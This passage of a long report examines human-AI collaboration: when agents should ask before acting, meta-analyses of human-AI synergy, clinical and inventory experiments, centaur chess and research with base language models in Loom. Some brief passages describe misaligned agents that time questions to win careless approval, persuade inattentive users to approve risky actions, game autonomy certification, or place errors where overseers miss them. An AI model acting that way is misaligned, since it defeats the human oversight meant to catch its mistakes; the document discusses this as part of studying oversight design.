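When she is an approver, the agent shows her the plan without inviting comments. It chooses the datasets itself, then asks her for a password and later asks her to confirm that the report will be a casual document with bullet points. So the agent consults her about the report's format but not about the choice of data, which will affect the conclusions far more. Feng and colleagues recognise that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential. Their scenarios sketch possible designs, and they did not measure how users fare with them.

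Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps partly because a plan shows them the approach while it is still easy to change, which a request to run one command seldom does. Users can also interrupt the work when a problem arises that the plan did not cover.

### When the machine's numbers are wrong

Horvitz's rule depends on the machine estimating p accurately. Suppose it estimates p at 0.9, but users in that situation want the action only 60% of the time. The machine acts, which is the worst of its three options. Acting is worth 0.6 on average, waiting 0.64 and asking 0.82.

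A machine can do similar damage if it misjudges how bad a mistake would be for the user. Perhaps p really is 0.9, but the action sends a confidential email, and sending it by mistake is worth −5 instead of 0. Acting is worth only 0.4, compared with 0.46 for waiting and 0.88 for asking. A machine that used the correct value of −5 would keep asking until p reached about 0.98.

The calculation also assumes that the person thinks about the question. Scerri and colleagues built this assumption into their system by treating any answer a user gave as correct. But in the Claude Code trial, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If users in the calendar example caught unwanted actions at that rate, asking about an unwanted action would be worth about 0.1 (0.7 × 0.136). Once that value falls below about 0.17, asking is not the best option at any p. The refusal rate also fell as the requests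 piled up, so each question made the next one less useful. A system that weighs every question separately leaves out this effect and will ask too often.

Designers can respond by relying less on the estimates. LookOut left its appointments for the user to correct and save, so mistakes were easy to fix even when p was wrong. Electric Elves users could forbid an action outright, even if Friday's calculation favoured it. Feng and colleagues similarly let the user of an approver-level agent specify in advance which actions need her consent. These rules work only for situations that somebody foresaw, and strict ones lead the agent to ask too many questions again.

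Fixed rules matter more if the agent may be misaligned. Horvitz's machine asks questions because that serves the user, but a misaligned agent could ask when it expects careless approval. Feng and colleagues worry that such agents could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. They propose that outside bodies test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. The tester first gives the agent no help, then adds approvals, then advice and closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds at its tasks. An agent that asks a question, waits five minutes and proceeds without an answer could succeed in the round without help, and would then count as fully autonomous no matter how many questions it had asked.

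## Whether a human-AI team does better than either alone

A machine that asks before it acts is useful only if the person's answer improves the result. Experimenters can check this by measuring three things on the same task: how well people do unaided (H), how well the AI does by itself (A) and how well the two do together (T). Two comparisons follow:

gain over the human alone = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

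Suppose a person scores 60 on a test, the AI scores 80 and the team scores 75. The team gains 15 points over the person alone, but synergy is −5 because the team scores 5 points below the AI alone. The company selling the AI can truthfully say it helps people, yet its customers would get better results from the AI alone. When the person is the stronger partner, the two measures are equal.

### Two meta-analyses

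A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review reported accuracy rates, error counts and quality ratings, so the team converted everything to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. It also includes a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

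The review's 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, gave 370 such comparisons, or effect sizes. The average gain over the human alone was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. Synergy, however, averaged −0.23, so on average teams did worse than the better partner would have done alone.

Synergy depended on which partner was stronger and on the kind of task. It was +0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. It was also lower when participants chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) than when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to rule out a true value of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

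Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts, so the person and the AI can each do what they do best. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments assigned them different subtasks in advance. Many researchers had tried to improve teams by having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence, but neither made a detectable difference.

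Most of these experiments used older systems that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) updates this work to cover generative AI and includes almost none of the same studies.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the human alone | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

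The update drew on 420 papers, but only 54 of its 451 experiments measured how the AI did alone. The others can show that AI helped people, but not that the people were needed. The lower synergy figure is also weak evidence that teams have become worse, because the two estimates' margins of error overlap and leaving out eight outlying experiments changes the lower one from −0.35 to −0.20.

Some of the factors that seemed to matter were different in the newer studies. People gained more when the AI explained its answers, and teams that divided the work had both larger gains and higher synergy. The 2024 review had found no significant effect of explanations or of dividing the work. But the 2026 analysis tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of its findings are likely to be due to chance. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other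 ways. The finding is a good reason to run more of these experiments, but it doesn't yet show that dividing the work causes better results.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, including finding the papers, deciding which to include and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on another company's model checked separate samples of 30 and agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, finding no errors in a sample of 30 is compatible with an overall error rate of up to about 10%, and two models may overlook the same mistake. The main pattern is fairly safe because the earlier review, which was done by hand, found it in different studies. The results about individual factors depend more on whether the agents classified each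 experiment correctly.

The update accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments probably used models well behind the current ones. Better models should increase the team's gain over the human alone. But they would also outperform people more often on decision tasks, and the 2024 review found the largest losses in those cases. Better models alone therefore give little reason to expect synergy.

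### Deciding whom to trust

One experiment in the 2024 review had people detect fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Team | 69% | 90% |
| Team that always trusts whoever is right | 88% | 95% |

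The last row shows how a team would score if it always trusted whichever member was right, assuming the person's errors are independent of the AI's. Both would be wrong about a hotel review with probability 0.27 × 0.45, or about 12%, so the team would score 88%. For birds, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.27 × 0.19, or about 95%.

Both teams had correct answers available that they didn't use, but the hotel team missed far more of them. Under the same assumption, exactly one partner is right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. If the team kept every answer both partners got right and was wrong whenever both were wrong, it must have sided with the right partner on about 60% of the reviews where only one was right to score 69% overall. Always following the AI would have been right on 69% of those reviews. For birds, when only one partner was right, the team sided with that partner about 86% of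 the time, while always following the person would have been right only 61% of the time.

Real errors are probably not independent, since a blurred photograph is hard for both people and AI, so the true ceilings are probably lower than 88% and 95%. But the partners can't have made all the same mistakes on the birds, because the team reached 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows what a heron looks like can see that the AI has misidentified one. The hotel participants were only 55% accurate, so they had little knowledge with which to judge the AI. People's habits may matter as well. If a person sticks to her own answers whenever she is unsure, the team does no worse than its better member when she is more accurate than the AI, but much worse when the AI is more accurate.

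### Conditions for synergy

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put this reasoning into general terms for yes-or-no questions. A team outperforms the AI if it corrects more of the AI's errors than it introduces:

T − A = P(team right, AI wrong) − P(team wrong, AI right)

It outperforms the person under the equivalent condition:

T − H = P(team right, person wrong) − P(team wrong, person right)

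Synergy requires the team to outperform both the person and the AI. If the team always keeps an answer on which the partners agree, only the disagreements matter. Each partner must then be right in more than half of the disagreements where the team sides with that partner. If the AI is the more accurate partner, it is enough for the person to meet this condition, because the team then outperforms the AI and therefore also the person.

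These conditions follow from counting cases, so no experiment could refute them. They are useful because they show what a person has to be able to do. Campagner and colleagues also cite a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) that a rule based only on each partner's overall accuracy generally can't produce synergy. The person needs some sign that the AI is wrong in a particular case. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the person using it knows he has just broken his leg.

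Campagner and colleagues tested the conditions on seven sets of medical data, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Synergy appeared in three of the seven. The disagreements in two of the data sets show the difference:

| Final diagnosis | Knee scans | Colon videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician kept her answer and was right | 202 | 954 |
| Clinician kept her answer and was wrong | 238 | 251 |
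| Clinician switched to the AI's answer and was right | 46 | 827 |
| Clinician switched to the AI's answer and was wrong | 21 | 540 |

With the knee scans, clinicians scored 76% alone, the AI scored 80% alone, and the team scored 77%. Clinicians were right only 46% of the time when they overruled the AI. With the colon videos, clinicians scored 77% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and the team scored 80%. Here, clinicians were right 79% of the time when they overruled the AI.

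In all four data sets without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the clinicians deferred to the AI too rarely. In those four data sets, clinicians kept their own answers in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. When they switched to the AI's answer, they were right at least 69% of the time. They had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

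The clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI in the three data sets with synergy, which fits the pattern in the 2024 review. But the AI was real in two of those three data sets and simulated in all four without synergy. Seven data sets are too few to separate the effect of the clinicians' relative accuracy from the effect of using a real AI.

People can also trust an AI too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on human and AI performance, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Telling people to trust AI more would have made the mammogram readings less accurate, although it would have helped with the knee scans.

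### A medical trial and an inventory game

The same review describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians worked on structured diagnostic cases. Those who could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to GPT-4 therefore scored only about 2 points higher than those without it and 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone, a synergy of −16.

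Other work has found a much larger gain over the human alone on some tasks. Margondai and colleagues report a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the AI could handle the work well. But a team can also do worse than the person alone. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct.

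Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found positive synergy in a stock-ordering game that 69 people played in a classroom. The game used sales data from the clothing company H&M. Players lost sales if they ordered too little and paid to store the surplus if they ordered too much. In one version, they saw an order recommended by a standard formula and then decided for themselves. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and the reasons for it. Scores measured profit as a share of what a player could earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

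Players who had the language model's advice scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, players alone or the language model alone, scored 0.484, so the synergy was 0.050, an improvement of about 10%. The players counted as "human alone" already had the formula's help, so the experiment measures what a language model and a person add to each other when both have an older kind of software.

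Players improved on the language model by noticing things it missed. In one game, some deliveries never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way, so its recommendation was low. The language model sometimes missed this and accepted the recommendation, while players ordered more. When the product was a blazer, players ordered less than the language model suggested in summer and more as autumn approached. The language model could also reason about seasons and lost deliveries, so the players helped by making different mistakes rather than by having a separate skill.

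Baek and colleagues point out that an average like this can be misleading. Suppose the AI scores 0.5, a weak player 0.3 and a strong player 0.7. If the weak player copies the AI and the strong player ignores it, their teams score 0.5 and 0.7, an average of 0.6. That is higher than both the AI's score and the players' unaided average, which are each 0.5, even though neither team outperformed its better member working alone.

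To find out whether individuals really benefited, the researchers would have needed to see the same person play the same game with and without the language model. They didn't have this, but they proved a lower limit on how many people benefit:

P(person benefits) ≥ max over t of [F_a(t) − F_b(t)]

Comparing the distributions of scores with and without teamwork gives a minimum for the share of people who benefit. Suppose that for 80% of people, neither their own score nor the AI's is above 0.5, but only 20% of people score 0.5 or less when teamed with the AI. Then at least 60% of people must do better in the team than either they or the AI would alone. For the three games, Baek and colleagues estimated minimums of about 60%, 30% and 36%.

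The two lower figures are less convincing than they look, because the largest gap between two small samples is almost never zero, even when the underlying groups are the same. With about 20 players in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of 20 points. The average benefit per person was clearly positive in only one of the three games, and in another the estimate was slightly negative. The overall synergy is well supported, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from people and the AI improving on each other and how much came from strong players ignoring advice they didn't need.

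The game favoured teamwork more than the medical trial did. Players and the language model were about equally good at the game, whereas GPT-4 did much better than the physicians. Players also got new information after every order, so a missing delivery or a jump in demand could show them that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, while physicians diagnosing separate cases get no such feedback as they work.

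### Whether synergy is the right goal

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that researchers should stop treating synergy, which they call complementarity, as the gold standard. Synergy is relative to how well each partner performs alone. If each is right 40% of the time, a team that is right 50% of the time has synergy, but patients still shouldn't rely on it. Nobody can have synergy with an AI that never makes mistakes, even though following it would be perfectly reliable.

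They also object that researchers can calculate synergy only once they know the correct answers, so a physician can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about her current patient. A team's overall advantage can hide worse results for one group of patients. The usual yes-or-no definition also treats a tiny improvement that takes an extra hour of work the same as a large one that takes no extra time. Finally, the concept lacks a clear theory of how the human's and the AI's judgments combine into one.

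Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a team's way of working is reliable, along with evidence about testing, training and monitoring. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis mainly needs to know how often the team's method gives correct diagnoses, and only secondarily whether it does better than the physician or the AI alone.

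By contrast, a hospital deciding whether to keep the physician involved needs to know the synergy, because a negative figure shows how much accuracy it loses by keeping her. It may have good reasons to accept that loss. Vaccaro and colleagues consider the gain over the human alone a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They also note that average accuracy can hide rare but very serious errors.

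Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, five of them severe, while the team makes 30 errors but only one severe one. Measured by accuracy, synergy is −1 percentage point. But if a severe error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, the AI's errors do 515 units of harm and the team's only 129. The person is worth including because she catches the most harmful errors. This benefit has to be shown for each use. The knee-scan clinicians introduced more errors than they corrected, and we can't tell from the counts whether the errors they introduced were milder.

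### What the experiments leave out

The synergy figures cover only tasks that the human and the AI can each attempt alone, because the comparison needs a separate score for each. Suppose a museum curator who speaks only one language knows the history of every object in a collection, and a language model can write in twelve languages but has no information about the objects. Together they could produce a multilingual guide that neither could produce alone. Any usable guide would count as synergy, but the 2024 review would have excluded an experiment of this kind.

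The experiments also include few long projects. Many have participants judge a series of separate cases, such as images, so an early mistake doesn't affect later work. In a project lasting months, a person may learn where the AI tends to fail, which would help the team, or lose the skill she needs to notice its failures. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 figures don't show how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills.

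The experiments also provide little evidence about safety. They measure accuracy, speed or quality, and the AI's mistakes are accidental or planted by the experimenters. A misaligned AI might make its errors where people are least likely to notice them. Clinicians who had judged a colon video correctly kept their answer about 64% of the time when the AI was wrong, and they could do much worse with a misaligned AI.

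In nearly all the systems in the 2024 review, the person judged the AI's advice. The most important omission for augmentation is teams in which the person directs the work. This leaves out most of what Engelbart had in mind, such as trying out designs, rearranging material and changing the question along the way. Chess players and programmers who work with AI provide some evidence about such teams.

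In one version of the inventory experiment, the language model placed the orders and players could write it guidance every four periods, but they could not edit an order before it took effect. This version scored 0.464, about the same as players alone and slightly below the language model alone. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance might change the result. By the three tests for who is the agent, this version is close to automation, with a person who sets the goal and occasionally comments. Synergy came from the version in which players made each decision themselves after reading the AI's reasons.

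## Chess played by humans and engines together

Since the 1990s, chess players have worked in teams with engines, computer programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves. Players call such a team a centaur. After getting a recommendation, the player can keep using the engine to examine other moves until her time runs out. The rules fix the team's goal, and the person chooses and plays every move, so centaur chess is a fairly pure case of augmentation.

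### Advanced chess and freestyle

In 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he tried playing with a computer, a format he called advanced chess. His opponent was the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, in León, Spain. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that each player had a PC with an engine of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. No engine competed alone in León, so the match doesn't show whether the teams were better than their engines.

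The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments, eight online events held between 2005 and 2008, allowed any combination of people and computers, and some engines competed alone. According to Kasparov, teams of humans and computers dominated even the strongest computers in the first tournament. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

The winner was a team called ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified its members as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and four engines, and beat a team of grandmaster strength 2.5–1.5 in the final. The Elo system, which chess uses to rate players, shows how unlikely this would have been without computers. It predicts a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, from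 the difference d between her rating and her opponent's:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. If one is rated 800 points higher, that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99, so the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated 1,000 points above the amateurs, who could expect about a third of a point from a hundred games against them. Some people suspected that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, had secretly helped ZackS, but Kasparov told ChessBase that he hadn't.

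Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. One tournament and a four-game final are limited evidence for this. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters would improve with ZackS's methods, and the amateurs' three computers may have helped them as much as the way they used them. But the conclusion fits what happened later. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster and tournament director, also observed that chess masters did rather badly in the early years of freestyle because they knew little about computers.

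### What the human did

*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) lists several ways a person could still improve an engine's analysis. A player could choose an opening that led to positions the opponent's engine handled badly. The player could also compare engines' conflicting analyses, choose between moves they rated equally, and decide which lines to spend more of the limited time on.

One of his examples shows how a person could help an engine by directing its search. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could either simplify into an equal endgame or continue his attack with a queen check. His engines rated both as about equal, so he simplified and missed a win. In later tests, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to prefer the check, and Stockfish took three minutes. But when someone entered the check and the three moves most likely to follow, Stockfish found the winning rook sacrifice in about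 half a minute. A person who suspected that the attack was promising could have entered those moves and saved the engine most of the search.

Wolff Morrow, an American correspondence champion, worked in a similar way. He told Nastasio (2018), in the interview *Talking modern correspondence chess*, that he played out the engine's suggestions, judged the resulting positions, then went back and made the engine examine his own ideas. He sometimes went through all the pawn moves, then the knight moves, then the bishop moves, to check moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. Morrow, who was still using a computer from 2008, thought that a player could reach a decent rating by "just parroting the engine" on a powerful computer, but could not reach the top.

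### Were the teams better than their engines?

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of moves in freestyle chess with that of engines playing alone. He took 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments and 849 by engines alone from the same years, then used Stockfish 4, a stronger engine released in 2013, to analyse the games to a depth of 19. He measured how often players chose Stockfish's preferred move and how much worse their moves were than that move on average, by Stockfish's evaluation. A third measure scaled these errors to the position, because players make larger errors when one side is clearly ahead.

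On the first measure, freestyle players had 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they did slightly worse than the engines. The difference could arise if the human often helped by choosing between moves of nearly equal value, which would bring the team closer to Stockfish's choices without making its errors much smaller.

Regan traces the shortfall to one group of engine matches, in which the engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, probably more time than most freestyle players had. The freestyle sample also presumably includes some engines that entered alone, which would make the two groups look more alike. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds analyzing a move, so its analysis could mark a deep idea as an error, but Regan argues that such an analysis still reflects the overall quality of play. His study shows that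 freestyle players chose different moves from engines, but it doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes.

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 offered a more direct comparison, because teams and engines played each other. Thirty participants played one another over two months, choosing before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. Their score of 55.7% corresponds to an advantage of about 40 Elo points.

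Some of this advantage came from playing White, which moves first, more often. Centaurs scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. An equal split of colours would have given them about 54%, or 31 points. With only 96 games, chance alone could produce a lead of this size. Centaurs scored only 50% against one private engine that its owners ran on very powerful computers (four wins, 22 draws and four losses). People had also prepared the engines' opening books, so the comparison leaves out some of the human contribution.

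Anson Williams of England and his helpers, playing as Intagrand, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points from 29 games, a point ahead of the runner-up, according to the table in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Williams had also won freestyle tournaments in 2007. His repeated success suggests that skill in running a team still made some difference in 2014, even if the average team was barely better than an engine.

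### Draws in correspondence chess

Since then, the best evidence has come from correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players in its world championship get 50 days for every ten moves. Wins have become very rare, even though this should favour the human, who has time to investigate an idea for days. The champion won six of 16 games in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, which ended in 2011, and three in its *World Championship 29 Final*, which ended in 2018.

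| World championship final | Drawn games | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|
| 29th (2015–2018) | 123 of 136 (90%) | Eight players shared the 13 wins |
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 119 of 136 (88%) | One player lost 13 of the 17 games |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 126 of 136 (93%) | One player died, and his ten remaining opponents received wins |

The share of draws in the 32nd final understates the trend. Of the 120 games that did not involve Steffen Bock, who finished last, 116 were draws, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Another player ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and reported in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a US Chess forum thread, that the final positions were even, so Bock may have lost some games for reasons unrelated to his moves. Jon Edwards won the title on a tie-break with two wins, one of which was due to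 a clerical error (Edwards 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*).

Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, told the federation's congress that all ten wins in the 33rd ICCF World Championship final resulted from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. Ten players shared the title. During the event, a participant in a forum thread started by Uski (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, predicted that if anyone won, it might be because an opponent had copied the engine's move incorrectly, and another suggested that somebody might withdraw.

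Prepared openings account for part of this, so Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, might leave more room for human ideas. The federation finished a Chess960 world cup in June 2026, but several players forfeited games by running out of time, which "significantly disturbed the final results", according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

### Why draws can hide a human contribution

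Edwards maintains that people still added something in 2022. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he describes the new opening moves and long manoeuvres in his recent games as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He considers engines weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. Against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, he had a four-step plan to make Black push a pawn down the board and then attack on the other side. He believed he could force the next pawn move, but doing so would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

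Edwards could be wrong about his plan, since nobody has shown that it would have won. But if he was right, he saw further than the engines and the result was still the same as if he had contributed nothing. This can happen whenever both sides play almost perfectly. Chess is too complex for anyone to have proved that perfect play leads to a draw, but experts already believed it in the 19th century. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes the first world champion, Wilhelm Steinitz, to that effect, and notes that top players have drawn more games as they have made fewer mistakes. If perfect play does lead to a draw, a better move changes the result only when the opponent makes a serious enough error.

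Suppose an engine alone makes a losing mistake in one game out of 100, and a human partner prevents half of these mistakes. If the team plays against the engine alone, it would win 1% of the games, lose 0.5% and draw the rest. It would score 50.25%, an advantage of less than two Elo points. A difference this small would take about 2,300 games to exceed the usual margin of error, and a world championship final has only 136.

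Every participant in the championship is a person with an engine, so even a much longer championship could show only whether one team is better than another, not whether the teams are better than an engine alone. The draws therefore don't show that the human adds nothing. They support only the conclusion that any remaining contribution is too small to affect results at this level, or that these tournaments can't measure it. To find out which, organisers would have to pit teams against engines with equal hardware, and start from positions in which one side is already at some disadvantage, so that fewer games end in draws.

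A person can notice where an engine should look without being the better player, so the size of the gap in strength also doesn't settle whether people can help engines. An engine rated 800 points above its partner would score 99% against her, but ZackS's members were probably even further below the best engines of 2005.

Human mistakes, by contrast, are still easy to see, because a player who copies a move incorrectly can lose a game that the engine would have drawn. In recent finals, people's demonstrable effects on the results were therefore mostly harmful, while any help they gave may have gone unnoticed because the games were drawn. A player who only wants a draw is probably safer letting the engine play by itself.

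### How far the analogy goes

An interviewee in Communications of the ACM called Kasparov's conclusion about process "Kasparov's Law" and was sure it applied to every field where people and machines cooperate. Others could use the later draws to argue that people will eventually become unnecessary in every field. Both arguments depend on other work resembling chess, which has fixed rules, a clear goal and a limit, perfect play, beyond which no player can improve.

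Mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules, so a computer can check a proof step by step. Most other research and nearly all policy lack such rules. A new tax changes how people behave, and a minister may know that her coalition is about to collapse when the AI has no information about it. People can therefore contribute more than they can in chess, where the engine has the whole position. But fixed rules also helped the centaurs, who could enter a few moves and find out within a minute whether a hunch was good. Nobody can test a pension reform that way, so people have more difficulty correcting the AI's mistakes or their own.

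The goal of chess is to win, and no one has to decide what winning means. In medical research, the goal may be clear, such as reducing deaths from a disease, but people still have to decide how much to spend and which side effects are acceptable. In policy, people often disagree about the goal itself. A better AI doesn't take over these decisions, which is a reason to expect humans to keep a role longer than in chess. However, the clear goal in chess also made it obvious that ZackS's process worked. A ministry with a bad process may not find out for years, and it could easily mistake a persuasive AI for a good one.

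Research and policy have no known ceiling, so a small human contribution, such as a better choice of question, could keep making a difference long after the AI has become very good. But the ceiling in chess also protects people who contribute nothing, because they can still draw by following their engines. In research, a team slightly worse or slower than an AI alone could keep falling further behind. Correspondence players also have days to think about each move, whereas in the faster freestyle games engines already gained time while people were operating their computers. Most other fields don't guarantee people that much time, and in several of these AI is putting pressure on the human role.

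## Cyborgism and research with base language models

In 2023, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed cyborgism, a method in which people do research with a base model. The model only continues text and doesn't search for anything, and the person supplies all the goal-direction. In human-AI chess teams, by contrast, the engine searches for winning moves and its human partner redirects the search now and then.

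Kees and janus mainly wanted to speed up alignment research. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand much of this research to AI assistants, while people mostly checked the results. Kees and janus objected that an assistant able to do research alone needs the same abilities as a dangerous autonomous agent, so every improvement to the assistant would bring such agents closer.

### The gaps a person fills

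Base models lack four things that an agent needs. Kees and janus wanted developers to leave these out and the person using the model to supply them, partly because each gap can also be useful.

| What the base model lacks | How this can help | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-direction: the text drifts instead of heading towards a result | The model can follow any line of thought | Decides where the text should go |
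| Long-term coherence: the text loses its thread, and one mistake makes others more likely | The model can approach a problem afresh | Keeps track of the argument and removes mistakes |
| Grounding: the model has no information about the present situation unless the text contains it | The model can reason from strange or false assumptions | Supplies the facts |
| Robustness: the quality varies widely | The best outputs can be unusually original | Picks the best and discards the rest |

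The last row shows why a researcher might want a model that most customers would find unusable. A chatbot's developer has to prevent bad answers because a user usually reads only one answer to a question, whereas a researcher who reads twenty continuations and keeps one cares only about the quality of the best.

Kees and janus also opposed developing "oracles", systems that only answer questions. A good oracle has to aim at correct answers, keep track of long chains of reasoning and have current facts, so building one fills most of the same gaps. This objection makes cyborgism much stricter than augmentation in general.

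Kees and janus admitted that the line would be hard to maintain, because usefulness and agency tend to increase together. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape, but eventually the best improvement is a computer that steers it. Similarly, in cyborgism, a record of which continuations a person selected is good data for training a model to select by itself. Kees and janus warned against this, but they also wanted to train custom models on records of people using them.

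### Simulators

Kees and janus call a base model a simulator. Its training data include court transcripts, physics papers and forum arguments, so it can continue a document in the style of many kinds of writer. It picks each word partly at random, so the same opening can lead to very different continuations. If the document opens with a sceptical physicist reviewing a proposal, the continuation will probably contain her objections. The physicist in the text may have goals, but the model could continue her opponent's speech just as well.

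Kees and janus expected a post-trained model to settle into one character, usually a helpful assistant, and to give much the same answer every time. Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse". They also expected post-training to make models more goal-directed, so that preferences nobody can inspect would influence the text.

Suppose a base model produces an unusual objection in 10% of its continuations, and post-training reduces this to 1%. A user who generates twenty continuations has an 88% chance of seeing the objection with the base model (1 − 0.9²⁰), but an 18% chance with the post-trained one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

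### A session in Loom

In 2020, janus began using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, through the text-adventure game AI Dungeon. The model's first continuation of a text was usually much worse than the best of several, but the game showed only one at a time and couldn't store alternatives. So janus built Loom, an interface that shows many continuations as a branching tree. *OpenLoom*, a proposed standard for such tools, traces the idea to a paper that Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published in February 2021.

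Suppose a researcher wants to know how a test for hidden goals in AI systems could fail. A session might go like this:

1. She writes a start. A direct question may only produce more questions, so she writes the beginning of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. It is a seminar transcript in which a speaker has just presented the test and a critic replies, "My worry is that".
2. She generates eight continuations, each about a paragraph long.
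3. She reads them. Three complain about the cost, two drift into a quarrel about funding, one praises the test and one is nonsense. In the last, the critic worries that a system could recognise the test from descriptions in its training data.
4. She selects that one and edits it. The paragraph ends with an invented reference, which she deletes because it would make further invented references more likely. She also changes "will" to "could".
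5. She adds "One way to check this would be" and generates eight more continuations. If they are all poor, she can go back to the seminar and follow the complaint about cost instead.

The public version of the program, socketteer's *loom*, also lets users bookmark passages, collapse branches and edit text directly in the tree.

janus generated anywhere from fewer than five continuations per step to about 100, and usually branched again within a paragraph. Their largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages. Its longest branch had about 300 pages, so some 97% of the text lay elsewhere in the tree. janus wrote very little by hand and steered mostly by selecting.

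Selection can achieve a lot because the choices multiply. A user who picks one of four paragraphs ten times reads only 40 paragraphs, but her choices single out one of 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible paths. But she never sees what would have followed the paragraphs she rejected. Large batches also take a long time to read. At 250 words a minute, she would need 40 minutes to read 100 continuations of 100 words each and choose one.

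Loom does well on two of the tests for who is the agent. The user makes a choice every paragraph or so, and nothing takes effect until she uses the text. However, the model writes the options she chooses from, and these may influence her more than she realises.

### What users reported

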